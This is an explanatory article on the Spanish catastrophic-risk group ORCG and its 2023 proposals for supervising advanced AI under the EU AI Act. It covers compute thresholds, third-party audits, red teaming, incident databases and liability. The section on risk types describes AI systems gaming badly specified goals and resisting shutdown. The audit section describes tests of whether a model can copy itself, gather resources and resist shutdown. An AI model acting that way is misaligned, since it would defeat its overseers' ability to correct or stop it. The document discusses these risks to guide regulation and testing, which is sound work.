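# The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales on AI governance in Spain

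## Who ORCG is and why it turned to Spain's AI rules

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, in English the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) is a small research and policy organisation that works on global catastrophic risks in Spanish-speaking countries. These are events that could do severe harm worldwide, such as a nuclear winter, a pandemic or the loss of control over very capable artificial intelligence. In 2023 ORCG proposed how Spain should supervise advanced AI under a law the European Union was still negotiating. It wanted to give most of the work to a Spanish agency that did not yet exist.

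ORCG started in February 2023 as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, the name on its first publications. In its first annual review, ORCG (2023) called itself a "scientific diplomacy organization", whose staff write studies and use them to bring experts and decision-makers together. AI was one of several subjects. In nine months the team also wrote reports on feeding Argentina after a catastrophe that blocks out sunlight and on detecting new infectious diseases in Guatemala.

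ORCG explained its choice of region in its theory of change, a document setting out how it expects its work to achieve its goals. Most groups working on catastrophic risk are in the English-speaking world, with fewer in central and northern Europe, so a newcomer in Latin America and Spain should find unused opportunities. ORCG then describes five steps to having an effect: officials put a risk on their agenda, come to understand it, write a policy and carry it out, and other countries then copy the policy. ORCG wrote the document after the Spanish AI project, so it partly describes what the team had already done. Spain suited the fifth step unusually well because the 26 other EU member states could adopt whatever it tried out under an EU law.

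Six people signed the Spanish AI report: Guillem Bas, Roberto Tinoco, Jaime Sevilla, Jorge Torres, Mónica Ulloa and Daniela Tiznado. Bas is ORCG's AI Policy Lead. Sevilla, who lists himself as ORCG's director, also works at Epoch, a research group that measures trends in machine learning. His work there influenced the proposals. ORCG wanted authorities to identify the most capable systems by the amount of computation used to train them, and Sevilla had co-written a study of how that amount has grown.

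ORCG continued its AI work after the EU agreed its AI law. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) looked at the potential of European supercomputers for AI research. ORCG's review of the year, *2024* (2024), mentions contacts with the new Spanish agency and participation in several working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. ORCG had funding for AI through 2025, but its other areas were short of money. On 30 April 2025, Torres, Tinoco, Bas and three colleagues published an "Emergency call for ORCG support". It is unclear whether the organisation is still operating in late 2026.

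### The AI Act, the sandbox and AESIA

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. ORCG worked from the draft, which it summarised in an appendix to Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023).

The draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covered three practices that the EU considered unacceptable and would ban: distorting people's behaviour so as to harm them, scoring people by their social conduct, and identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other bodily features, with exceptions for emergencies. High-risk systems, the next level, operate in sensitive areas such as essential infrastructure, education, hiring, policing and border control. A company that puts one on the market, which the Act calls the "provider",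 must look for risks before and after the sale, reduce them to an acceptable level, keep technical documentation, make human supervision possible and report serious incidents. In most cases the provider also checks its own compliance. Limited-risk systems mainly have to meet transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and minimal-risk systems face almost no requirements. The law does not cover purely military systems.

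These levels depend on a system's intended use. That works well enough for software that ranks job applicants, but much less well for a model that can both draft letters and write attack code. ORCG held that advanced systems carry risks whatever their use, and much of its Spanish work is an attempt to fit them into a law that classifies systems by use. The adopted Act partly does this by setting separate duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It also renumbers many of the articles that ORCG cited. For example, the rules on sandboxes moved from Article 53 to Article 57.

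A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which companies try out legal requirements on their own systems, with guidance from the authorities. Companies apply through a public call, and those selected receive expert advice and a controlled setting in which to test a product before launch. The authorities learn where the rules are unclear or too costly. The draft Act required the authorities to report every year to the Commission and to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which links the national supervisors. Spain and the Commission presented the first sandbox for the Act in June 2022, with a budget of 4.3 million euros from EU recovery funds and an expected length of about three years.

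The draft also required each member state to choose a supervisor. Spain created a new one, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), based in A Coruña. Two laws of 2021 and 2022 had authorised the agency, and the government approved its statute on 22 August 2023, two months after the date on ORCG's report. Spain's official gazette, the BOE, published the statute as *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023). AESIA has its own legal personality and assets. It may inspect, verify and sanction, and it holds every administrative power it needs for its purpose except expropriation. It also promotes test environments and runs a voluntary certification scheme for private bodies. Its supervision was to be voluntary until the European rules applied. The health ministry and the medicines agency kept their powers over medical products, and the labour inspectorate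 kept its powers over working conditions.

AESIA's statute limits its independence. The agency belongs to a ministry through the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), and the head of SEDIA is also AESIA's president. The president proposes the agency's director and breaks ties on its governing council. SEDIA's job is to promote the digital economy, so one official leads both the promotion of AI and its supervision. The BOE text provides for "technical independence", but that rests on the professional standards of the staff, and the president is a political appointee. The ministry has since changed its name, but the arrangement remains the same, according to AESIA's *Información Institucional*, which now cites the adopted Act as the basis for the agency's power to inspect and sanction.

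### Why 2023 looked like an opening

ORCG saw two ways for Spain to have influence. The first was the sandbox. By testing the Act early, Spain would set precedents for everyone who applied it later, and a small, controlled programme could also try out policies that went further than the Act required. The second was Spain's presidency of the Council of the European Union, the body in which the member states' governments negotiate laws. Spain would hold the presidency in the second half of 2023, when the final bargaining over the Act was due.

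Both rested on a broader claim about the reach of European law, which Riesgos Catastróficos Globales took from a 2022 study of the "Brussels effect" by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung. The Brussels effect is the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond the EU because its market is too large for big companies to give up. A company that must build a compliant product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere, and other governments may copy the rules. If this holds for AI, good auditing practices developed in a Spanish pilot could influence what developers do in California.

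This argument depends on many steps, and some of the experts ORCG interviewed questioned them. Anderljung himself pointed out that companies can meet certain requirements in one jurisdiction only, in which case those requirements don't spread. Toni Lorente of The Future Society, a policy institute, warned that lessons from the sandbox would not apply to general-purpose systems unless the sandbox tested the rules on some. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist and former member of Spain's advisory council on AI, doubted the whole exercise because rehearsing rules that might still change could waste time and money. He had a point, since the Commission, the Council and the Parliament were then working from three different texts. His objection applies to practice in meeting the exact wording of an article, which loses its value if the article changes, but not to practice in auditing or collecting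 incidents.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 9 December 2023, while Spain still held the EU Council presidency. ORCG gave the presidency much of the credit and claimed some for itself. *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, from early 2024, makes the fairly modest claim that ORCG supplied information for a formula that ties a developer's duties to criteria such as training computation. In its theory of change, ORCG went further and wrote that legislators had adopted several of its proposals. The final text does resemble what ORCG asked for, but neither document traces a provision back to ORCG. Other organisations wanted similar things, and by June 2023 the Parliament had already written external evaluation of the largest models into its own version, so it is unclear how much ORCG influenced the final text.

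### From four proposals to nine

The team published its ideas in two rounds. The first was a short article in April 2023, "Proposals for the AI Regulatory Sandbox in Spain", which suggested independent audits, public monitoring of the most capable models, exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and a shared database of incidents. The team called these proposals exploratory and expected their costs to be relatively low, but gave no figures.

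The June report expanded the four recommendations to nine. Four concern the development of AI systems, three concern the period after launch, and the last two would extend the rules to general-purpose models and provide guidance on military uses. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales named the Spanish bodies that should carry out most of the recommendations, though it named none for the last two. This is the longer document's most useful addition. AESIA appears in six of the nine. An English version followed the Spanish one, as did a September 2023 foreword by Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist member of the European Parliament.

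ORCG based its recommendations on a literature review and twelve interviews. It chose interviewees for their fit with the report's contents and their availability. Eight worked at organisations close to ORCG's own concerns, including the Future of Life Institute, the Alignment Research Center and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Two of those eight had co-written the study of training computation with Sevilla. The other four interviewees were two academics, García del Blanco, and one public official, Beatriz García del Pozo of Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute (INCIBE). None represented SEDIA, which was setting up the sandbox, or a company that develops AI. ORCG admitted that its access to institutions was limited because many were still waiting to learn what their role would be. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what AI safety specialists thought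 in mid-2023, but little evidence of whether Spanish companies or officials could carry out the proposals.

The literature review is uneven. It covers research on AI risk, research on policy and six official documents, mostly in a sentence or two each, and it contains at least one mistake. The main text correctly describes a proposal by Jakob Mökander and colleagues to audit language models in three layers: the developer's governance, the model and its applications. The appendix wrongly describes these as the input, attention and output layers of a neural network. The mistake does not affect the recommendations, which follow the correct reading, but it suggests that the team was working fast.

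### Two kinds of risk

ORCG classified the dangers of AI before it proposed any remedies. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales offered the classification separately as a mental framework for policymakers. It divides the dangers by whether someone is behind the harm.

In adversarial risks, a state, a criminal or terrorist group, or an AI system pursuing its own goals directly causes the harm. ORCG listed three such threats: cyberattacks and other unauthorised access, the development of strategic technologies such as weapons, and the manipulation of users. Its most striking example is a private-sector team's AI model that generated 40,000 new and potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. The team meant no harm, but someone else might use such a model to cause it.

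ORCG described three ways an AI system could itself cause harm. In the simplest, developers specify the goal badly, and the system finds a way to score well that they had not foreseen. A program rewarded for making money on the stock market, for example, might learn to manipulate the market. In the second, the goal seems right until circumstances change. A model trained on people's ratings to give correct answers may instead learn to give answers the raters believe are correct, and nobody can see the difference until the raters are wrong. The third involves what researchers call instrumental goals, intermediate aims that help with almost any final one. A system cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so a capable system may resist being switched off, whatever its task.

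*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, 2023, English version) cites an OpenAI experiment as evidence that such behaviour already existed. In the experiment, AI players of hide-and-seek learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although nobody had rewarded them for touching the objects. This is weak evidence, because holding the ramps was simply good play in that game. The players did seize resources as a means to an end, but the experiment did not test whether a system would act against its developers.

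Structural risks come from using AI on a massive scale or in high-stakes settings, even if every system works as intended and no one misuses it. ORCG listed five: job losses, economic inequality, the amplification of bias, a public that can no longer tell reliable information from false, and the automation of critical decisions. One example of bias is in US mortgage lending, where algorithms judge applicants from ethnic minorities less accurately, mainly because the data contain too few of them.

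The sorting affects two of the main remedies. An audit, in which an independent body examines a developer or its model, should concentrate on dangers from the system itself, including what it can do and whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. Red teaming, in which people take an attacker's role to find weaknesses, has to cover human misuse as well. This distinction is sensible because a model that does well on any test of whether it follows its developers' wishes can still be dangerous if it is just as obedient to a criminal.

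ORCG's recommendations do less to address structural risks. ORCG observed that a focus on adversarial risks leads policymakers to concentrate on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a tool or a system misbehaves. Yet most of its nine recommendations apply at that step, and none deals directly with job losses or the concentration of wealth. Those threats are covered only in the red-teaming exercises, where participants would imagine that the harm has already happened and work backwards to its causes. One reason is surely the AI Act, which regulates products one at a time and gives a supervisor like AESIA little authority over the wider economy.

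## Finding and testing the most capable systems before release

ORCG's most detailed proposals were for Spain to identify the most capable AI systems, which it called *sistemas punteros* (frontier systems), and have outsiders test them before release. A system would count as frontier if its training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions or multiplications. By Epoch's estimates, only OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed that threshold as of June 2023.

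### Screening by training compute

ORCG chose training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because a developer knows the total before the model is tested. Training on this scale also takes a lot of space and electricity, so it is hard to hide. ORCG expected companies to be more willing to disclose a total than to hand over their data or code.

Bas's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* describes two ways to work out the total compute used to train a model. The developer can count the operations in one pass through the network and multiply by the number of passes. An outsider can multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the run achieved (usually 30 to 40%) and the length of the run in seconds. If a model is surprisingly good for the compute its developer reports, an auditor has reason to ask questions.

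The authorities would start with the EU's public database of high-risk systems (Article 60 of the draft, Article 71 of the adopted Act) and look for large compute totals. This would not have worked as written, because the database doesn't include compute figures. It holds the provider's details, the system's purpose, the countries where it is on sale and a declaration that it complies. Compute figures belong in the technical documentation, which the developer keeps. A general-purpose model with no declared high-risk use might not be in the database at all. ORCG later recognised part of the problem. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023), its recommendations for the final negotiations on the Act, suggested adding compute to the database entry.

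Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who also doubted the value of the sandbox, objected more fundamentally that technology can have a large ethical impact however little compute it uses. That is true of a program that scores mortgage applicants, which needs almost no compute by these standards but can still treat thousands of people unfairly. But the Act's list of high-risk uses already covers such programs, and ORCG's threshold only decides which systems get extra scrutiny. Small specialised models with dangerous abilities, such as those for drug discovery, are a harder case. Bas admitted that a compute threshold would miss them and suggested that developers report what kind of data they train on. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, also took training data into account, setting its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological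 sequences.

ORCG wanted developers to register a frontier system at least three months before selling it in the EU, so that the authorities had time to check it. The three-month figure came from Markus Anderljung. In the long run, ORCG wanted developers to report large projects before training began. Marius Hobbhahn, the director of Apollo Research, went further and told ORCG that developers should need an authority's approval for training plans above a certain size. The case for acting so early is that some abilities appear unexpectedly during training, and a developer who finds a dangerous one can still stop, or delete the model before anyone steals it. *The EU AI Act* (Bas, Salinas and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% favoured assessing models before release and 78% favoured registering large training runs in advance.

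Under Article 52 of the adopted Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of knowing that it will. Companies plan such runs well ahead, so the notice may arrive before training ends, possibly earlier than ORCG's three months. However, the Act sets no waiting period between the notice and the sale, and nobody has to approve the training plan.

ORCG also wanted authorities to trace the production and import of the newest chips, so that they would notice anyone gathering enough for a large run, even in secret. The supply chain depends on a few companies, which makes the trade easier to follow. Bas later thought it more practical for Europe to have cloud companies check their customers' identities and keep records of large runs. Most big data centres are outside the EU, though, so this would need other governments' help. The adopted Act contains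 neither measure.

The last step concerned public supercomputers. EuroHPC, a European partnership, allocates time on them in several countries. Under its 2023 policy, it could penalise groups for "unethical behaviour" in later application rounds. ORCG wanted EuroHPC to reject AI projects with poor risk management and immediately suspend any that broke the rules after starting. ORCG was especially concerned about the largest allocations.

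### What 10²⁵ operations amount to

ORCG's Spanish example was MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales gave its top speed as 314 petaflops, or 3.14 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that speed the threshold is a long way off:

10²⁵ ÷ (3.14 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about a year.

But this is the wrong speed for AI. Supercomputer rankings measure calculations on 64-bit numbers, which are precise to about sixteen digits and suit physics or climate simulations. Neural networks need much less precision, so developers train them mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and AI chips can do many more of these lower-precision calculations per second.

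Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *MareNostrum 5* lists 4,480 Nvidia Hopper chips, four in each of 1,120 nodes. TOP500's *MareNostrum 5 ACC* gives this part of the machine a theoretical peak of 249 petaflops on 64-bit numbers. Figures that Bas and Acelas collected for other clusters imply that one H100, a chip of this type, can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. All 4,480 together reach about 4.4 × 10¹⁸, or 4,400 petaflops, which cuts the year to 26 days. No real run reaches the peak, so the table also gives times at 30 to 40% of it. The last row is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI was running in 2024.

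| Machine and arithmetic | Operations per second | Time for 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5, 64-bit, peak | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | about a year |
| MareNostrum 5, 16-bit, peak | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ | 26 days |
| MareNostrum 5, 16-bit, 30–40% of peak | 1.3–1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 65–87 days |
| xAI cluster, 16-bit, 30–40% of peak | 3–4 × 10¹⁹ | 3–4 days |

On paper, Spain had a machine that could train a frontier system, but no project would get all of it. EuroHPC reserves up to 20% of the time on suitable machines for AI and data-intensive projects. A single project that took that whole share of MareNostrum 5 would need roughly 11 to 14 months to train such a system. Bas and Acelas concluded that companies were unlikely to train frontier models on Europe's public machines, since the leading developers had far bigger ones of their own. Conditions on access would therefore have stopped very little. ORCG had already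 conceded in 2023 that Spain had no training projects on the American or Chinese scale, and it valued MareNostrum mainly as a place to practise monitoring. The machine has since gained a partition for AI training, which RES, the Spanish supercomputing network, lists at 28.8 exaflops on 4-bit numbers. At peak speed, that would cut the training time to four days if a run could use 4-bit numbers throughout.

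The threshold itself also ages. Researchers keep finding better training methods, and ORCG assumed that every nine months this progress is worth a doubling of compute. After *t* months, a developer could then match the results of a 10²⁵ run with

10²⁵ × 2^(−*t*/9) operations.

Over the 42 months from June 2023 to December 2026, the number of operations needed for the same result would fall by a factor of about 25, from 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²³. MareNostrum could perform that many in about three days of realistic use.

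The nine-month figure comes from research on image recognition and is uncertain. Bas later gave a range of 5 to 13 months for language models, which puts the equivalent in December 2026 between 3 × 10²² and 10²⁴. The threshold should not necessarily have fallen just as fast, because, as Bas pointed out, regulators also come to understand older models better and can worry about them less. The threshold has to come down if the danger lies in a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a weapon, but it should rise with the frontier if the danger lies in models being ahead of what anyone understands. ORCG wanted officials to review the number regularly, and the adopted Act lets the Commission change it without a new law.

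### Who would audit, and how

Every system over the threshold would need a third-party audit before release and every year while in use. The audit would follow the three layers proposed by Jakob Mökander and colleagues, covering the organisation's risk management, the model's abilities and limits, and the effects and legality of products built on the model.

ORCG gave priority to auditing the model itself, to find out what it could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Its example was ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center. The project's testers begin with a harmful scenario, such as a model that copies itself, gathers money and computers, and resists being switched off. They then test in a simulated environment whether the model can carry out the steps involved. Lawrence Chan of the Alignment Research Center told ORCG that such tests can cost far more than running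 a model through standard question sets. He also thought that evaluation rules would only give researchers more time, because regulations often don't last.

Companies worry about leaks, and Meta's model LLaMA had leaked in early 2023. ORCG therefore wanted auditors to use the model through a controlled connection or on the developer's own hardware, under strict confidentiality contracts. Hobbhahn suggested that the company could instead run the test itself while the auditor supervises. These arrangements protect the model, but an auditor who sees only its answers learns little about why it gives them, and ORCG wanted auditors to examine its internal workings where possible. Bas and Acelas later proposed a secure computing cluster where researchers could work on the model's internal parameters without taking them away.

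In Spain, specialised private firms would do the audits and report to AESIA. The developer would pay from its technical safety budget. That seems fair, since a developer that can afford a 10²⁵ FLOP training run can afford an audit, but it gives auditors a reason to please their client, as in financial auditing. ORCG named Deloitte and PwC as the obvious candidates because of their size and their experience with algorithms. It also wanted public money for non-profits such as the Eticas Foundation, which it thought more likely to develop new methods.

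ENAC, Spain's national accreditation body, would coordinate the auditors and help write their standards. It already checks the competence of inspection and testing bodies, and had accredited more than 50 in information technology. But ORCG also suggested that ENAC act as a "notified body", the Act's term for an organisation that assesses products itself. EU Regulation 765/2008 forbids this, since national accreditation bodies may not offer the services of the bodies they accredit.

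A more serious problem was that hardly anyone knew how to do this work. Charlotte Siegmann warned ORCG that European regulators might lack the experience to test these models. Anderljung wanted several teams to look for flaws independently and at the same time, and saw a danger in leaving the job to a handful of organisations. Bas and colleagues noted that, according to the Parliament's draft of the Act, expertise was lacking and auditing methods were still under development. ORCG proposed training people during the sandbox and letting standards and practice improve together. Baeza-Yates suggested certifying the way a company builds its models instead, much as the ISO 9000 standards certify quality management. An ordinary auditor could do that, but a company can follow a good process and still produce a dangerous model.

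For high-risk systems below the threshold, ORCG accepted internal checks. It wanted a separate audit team that answers to the company's board, and a public record of each system's purpose, training data and the people responsible for it. It also backed AESIA's plan to offer software that automatically analyses a company's code and training data, which would help small companies most.

The adopted Act requires less outside auditing than ORCG wanted. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but they may do this themselves. The July 2025 code of practice is closer to what ORCG wanted. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception shows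 that qualified evaluators were still scarce. The code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

### INCIBE's paid attackers

To cover misuse by people as well, ORCG proposed a standing network of red-teamers, run by the cybersecurity institute INCIBE. The proposal was based on OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 before release, when outside specialists tried to get the model to produce hate speech, disinformation, weapon-making instructions and help with cyberattacks. OpenAI said the exercise uncovered new risks and that its countermeasures reduced many of them.

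The Spanish network would bring together academics and specialists in fields such as chemistry, nuclear physics, law, health and education. Members would be paid, take a psychometric test and sign a strict confidentiality contract. The test makes sense, because the job consists of learning how to do harm with a powerful tool. Companies and the state would share the costs, so that a small developer could get the same scrutiny as a rich one. (A separate proposal, for attacks on critical infrastructure, gave the lead to the military.)

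INCIBE had relevant experience. It runs cyber exercises, and it had decided to take a scheme that tests banks with simulated attacks and extend it to other industries. But Beatriz García del Pozo told ORCG that INCIBE's mission was the cybersecurity of citizens and companies. Judging whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents would work takes different expertise, most of which INCIBE would have had to hire. The proposal also gave INCIBE no power to demand access to a model, so an American developer could have declined unless AESIA or Brussels made the exercise a condition of sale.

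### Brussels takes over the largest models

All of this depended on the Act covering general-purpose models. When ORCG published its first proposals in April 2023, a reader commented that the Act was "somewhat irrelevant" to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) because it mainly regulated how AI is used. The reader still expected the Act to help by pushing countries to set up AI regulators, and thought well-run ones could become examples for others and add a layer of defence.

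ORCG shared the worry about uses, and it asked lawmakers to name general-purpose systems and foundation models explicitly in the EU AI Act. Developers of foundation models would have had every duty that applied to high-risk systems, plus the extra duties ORCG proposed. The adopted Act partly follows this proposal. All developers of general-purpose models must meet some basic requirements, mostly on documentation and copyright, with lighter rules for open-source models. The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, though the developer may contest this and the Commission may add models below that threshold.

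The Act now covers the most capable models, but national regulators have little to do with them. Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin using these powers. AESIA can ask the Commission to step in, and it can supervise a product that a Spanish company builds on someone else's model. If one company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office supervises both.

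The work ORCG had planned for AESIA, screening frontier systems and receiving their audits, therefore went to Brussels. ORCG itself had come to support this by October 2023, when Bas asked for a European AI Office to set the thresholds and receive evaluators' reports. It makes sense for a handful of developers, nearly all of them outside Europe, to deal with one strong supervisor instead of 27 weak ones. Bas also wanted the office to be an independent body with its own legal personality, but the EU made it part of the Commission.

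### ORCG and the number in the law

The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the one ORCG proposed in June 2023. This seems to support ORCG's statement that it contributed information to the compute criterion, but the match may well be a coincidence. GPT-4 had taken an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and 10²⁵ is the obvious round number for a threshold just below that. ORCG had also lowered its recommendation before lawmakers chose the threshold. In October, Bas recommended starting at 10²⁴ operations, a level that seven models had already passed. The later note on highly capable AI repeated the 10²⁴ figure and advised against putting any number in the text of the law, because it would go out of date. Lawmakers wrote the higher threshold into Article 51, though they let the Commission update it.

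The idea was not ORCG's alone. Bas wrote that stricter rules for a top tier of models had recently gained support, and that Spain's Council presidency had already proposed such a category. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, listed a range of groups that wanted rules for these models, including several that wanted them in tiers. Google (2023) told negotiators in October that compute was an unsuitable criterion, so the option was clearly under discussion by then. At the start of December, about a week before the deal, the governments of France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

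ORCG's papers could have helped the presidency defend a compute threshold against that opposition, and "contributed information" fairly describes what they offered. Sevilla's expertise later reached the Commission through *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study on how to apply the threshold. He wrote it with three other researchers, and the Commission's own research centre published it.

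## Handling incidents, withdrawals and national security risks

The EU took over supervision of the largest models, but Spanish authorities would still have to deal with most accidents. National supervisors remain responsible for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a water supply. ORCG wanted them to collect incident reports, keep the original developer responsible and plan how to take a harmful product off the market.

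### Collecting incidents and foreseeable risks

Companies learn from their own accidents but have good reason to hide them from others. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales therefore wanted AESIA to keep a database, with company names removed, of every serious incident that providers reported under the Act (Article 62 of the draft, now Article 73). Specialists would look for patterns, and the authorities would publish the lessons once a year. Every provider would have to use these lessons to update its risk management.

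ORCG had existing systems to draw on. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already collected and anonymised reports from national authorities and published an annual summary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, was based on an idea from aviation. INCIBE would help AESIA, since INCIBE's emergency response team kept a public list of more than 75,000 security flaws in technology products. ORCG wanted the European Artificial Intelligence Board to connect the national databases. After negotiators agreed on the Act, ORCG offered to support the Board's work.

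Removing names should make companies more willing to report, but a hospital choosing software then cannot find out which product has failed. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told ORCG that real incidents should be public, though he would keep red-teaming exercises private. Aviation handles this by naming the aircraft in accident reports but letting pilots report near misses in confidence.

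A second database would hold risks that had not yet caused harm. ORCG thought it dangerous to learn only from accidents, because a sufficiently capable system might do irreparable damage the first time. Auditors and red-teamers would send the authorities their main findings. The draft Act already required providers to look for "known and foreseeable" risks but did not define either word. ORCG favoured definitions by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. Under these, a risk is known if a reasonable effort by the company would have revealed it, and foreseeable if it hasn't happened yet but someone can already identify it. AESIA would have to decide how much effort is reasonable, because otherwise developers could plead ignorance.

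A list of untried ways to cause harm would also interest attackers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told ORCG that he would keep most evaluation results unpublished for this reason. ORCG did not say who could read the full entries on risks.

The adopted Act sets reporting deadlines but creates neither database. A provider has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The national authority must act within seven days and inform the Commission. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office instead. Lawmakers added violations of fundamental rights to the 2021 draft's definition of a serious incident, but removed events that "might have led" to harm. Uuk had asked for near misses to be included, which he saw as opportunities to learn.

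Spain's experience with cyberattacks suggests that a duty to report is not enough to produce a usable database. According to Cortes Generales' *Informe de la Ponencia de análisis de las amenazas en el ciberespacio* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the Spanish parliament, Spain has no system for counting all its cyber incidents, and organisations report to different bodies under different criteria. The report lists 266,594 INCIBE incidents for 2023 in one passage and just over 83,000 in the private sector in another, without explaining the difference. Police witnesses thought that up to 80% of cybercrime victims never report the crime, often in cases of romantic fraud or sexual extortion. A company whose product has hurt someone has even more reason to keep quiet than these victims, who had done nothing wrong.

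### Who answers for a modified or stolen model

Under Article 28 of the draft, a company that substantially modified an AI system took over the provider's duties, and the original provider no longer had any. ORCG worried that developers would then care too little about what others did with their systems. It wanted the original provider to stay legally responsible if the system's purpose changed, or if any use posed an unacceptable risk, even if the user had ignored the instructions. The provider would also be responsible for copies and imitations of a model that had leaked or been stolen because of poor security.

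The aim was to make developers protect their models. As an example, ORCG cited OpenAI, which reviewed customers' applications, limited the number of requests and monitored data for signs of misuse. Standard contracts would extend these controls to everyone who built on a model, and small companies in the sandbox could test them with the original developers.

The case for holding developers responsible is strongest when a model leaks, because only the developer controls the security of its servers. Responsibility for "any use" is harder to defend, because no developer can foresee everything a determined user will do, and customers have less reason to be careful if someone else will take the blame. It's also unclear what counts as an imitation, since a rival can train a model on another model's answers without stealing anything. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download would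 be the most exposed, because they can't monitor how the models are used.

Lawmakers chose the opposite rule in Article 25 of the adopted Act. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies that system or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. These are duties towards the regulator, while victims seeking compensation rely mainly on product liability law. A revised EU directive extends that law to software sold after 9 December 2026.

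A draft Spanish law to apply the Act left a further gap. Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (2026), pointed out in its opinion on the bill that using a system for a purpose its provider never intended was neither a serious nor a very serious offence. ORCG had wanted to hold the developer responsible for such misuse, but the bill was lenient even towards the user who committed it.

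### Planning a withdrawal

Article 65 of the draft (Article 79 of the adopted Act) lets authorities order a company to correct a dangerous system or take it off the market. Charlotte Siegmann told ORCG that companies using large language models should have plans for removing them if necessary. ORCG agreed that this was missing from the rules, which required authorities to withdraw dangerous products but did not specify how, or how a developer should release a system so that it could later be withdrawn.

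ORCG asked SEDIA to write a market surveillance plan for AI, based on Spain's plan for telecommunications equipment. Officials would first study the market and the risks of each system. High-risk systems would get their own inspection campaigns, and every foundation model would have to pass regular checks.

In the second phase, inspectors would run the system in the cloud or on the provider's hardware and read its technical documentation. If the system posed a marked risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they could suspend sales while a laboratory tested it. In the third phase, officials would analyse the results and order corrections, restrictions or a ban. Providers would have to monitor their systems' logs in real time for serious incidents and include in their contracts the right to cut customers off.

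The telecommunications plan was not an encouraging model. It reported that many illegal devices came from outside the EU through online shops and that inspectors could not trace the supply chain. ORCG expected AI to be even harder to supervise. A router behaves much the same in the laboratory as in a customer's home, but an AI provider can change its system overnight, and the system's behaviour may depend on each customer's data.

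Under the adopted Act, authorities can give a company at most 15 working days to act, and if it fails to do so, they can ban or withdraw the system themselves. High-risk systems must also have a stop button or something similar, but this only lets an operator stop one installation, not the others.

Money is another obstacle. The Spanish government expected its bill to cost nothing, because AESIA already had staff and could help other authorities with technical matters. The Agencia Española de Protección de Datos objected that this estimate left out the cost of handling incidents, withdrawing products and warning the public. It estimated its own new duties under the Act would require about 3 million euros and 38 posts, and later added 450,000 euros.

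### An invented case: chlorine in the water supply

The following case is invented. A Spanish company sells an AI system that decides how much chlorine to add to drinking water. One town's water company hires a contractor to adapt it to an old plant, who retrains it on the plant's data. Six months later, a technician replaces a sensor with one that reports in a different unit. The system adds far too much chlorine, and 40 people need hospital treatment.

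The water company must tell the seller and AESIA immediately, and the seller has 15 days to file its report. Both the water company and the seller have a reason to blame the sensor, because the law requires a report only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. If they keep quiet, AESIA may hear of the case only from the hospital or an employee. The Spanish bill includes an anonymous channel to AESIA for such tip-offs, but ORCG's nine recommendations do not.

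Suppose AESIA finds out and suspends sales while a laboratory examines the system. If the retraining was a substantial modification, which lawyers can spend weeks arguing about, the contractor is now the provider. It has three employees, and none of them can explain why the original model relied on the sensor. The seller probably could, but it only has to give the contractor information and help. Under ORCG's rule the seller might still be responsible, which would give it a stronger reason to look for the fault.

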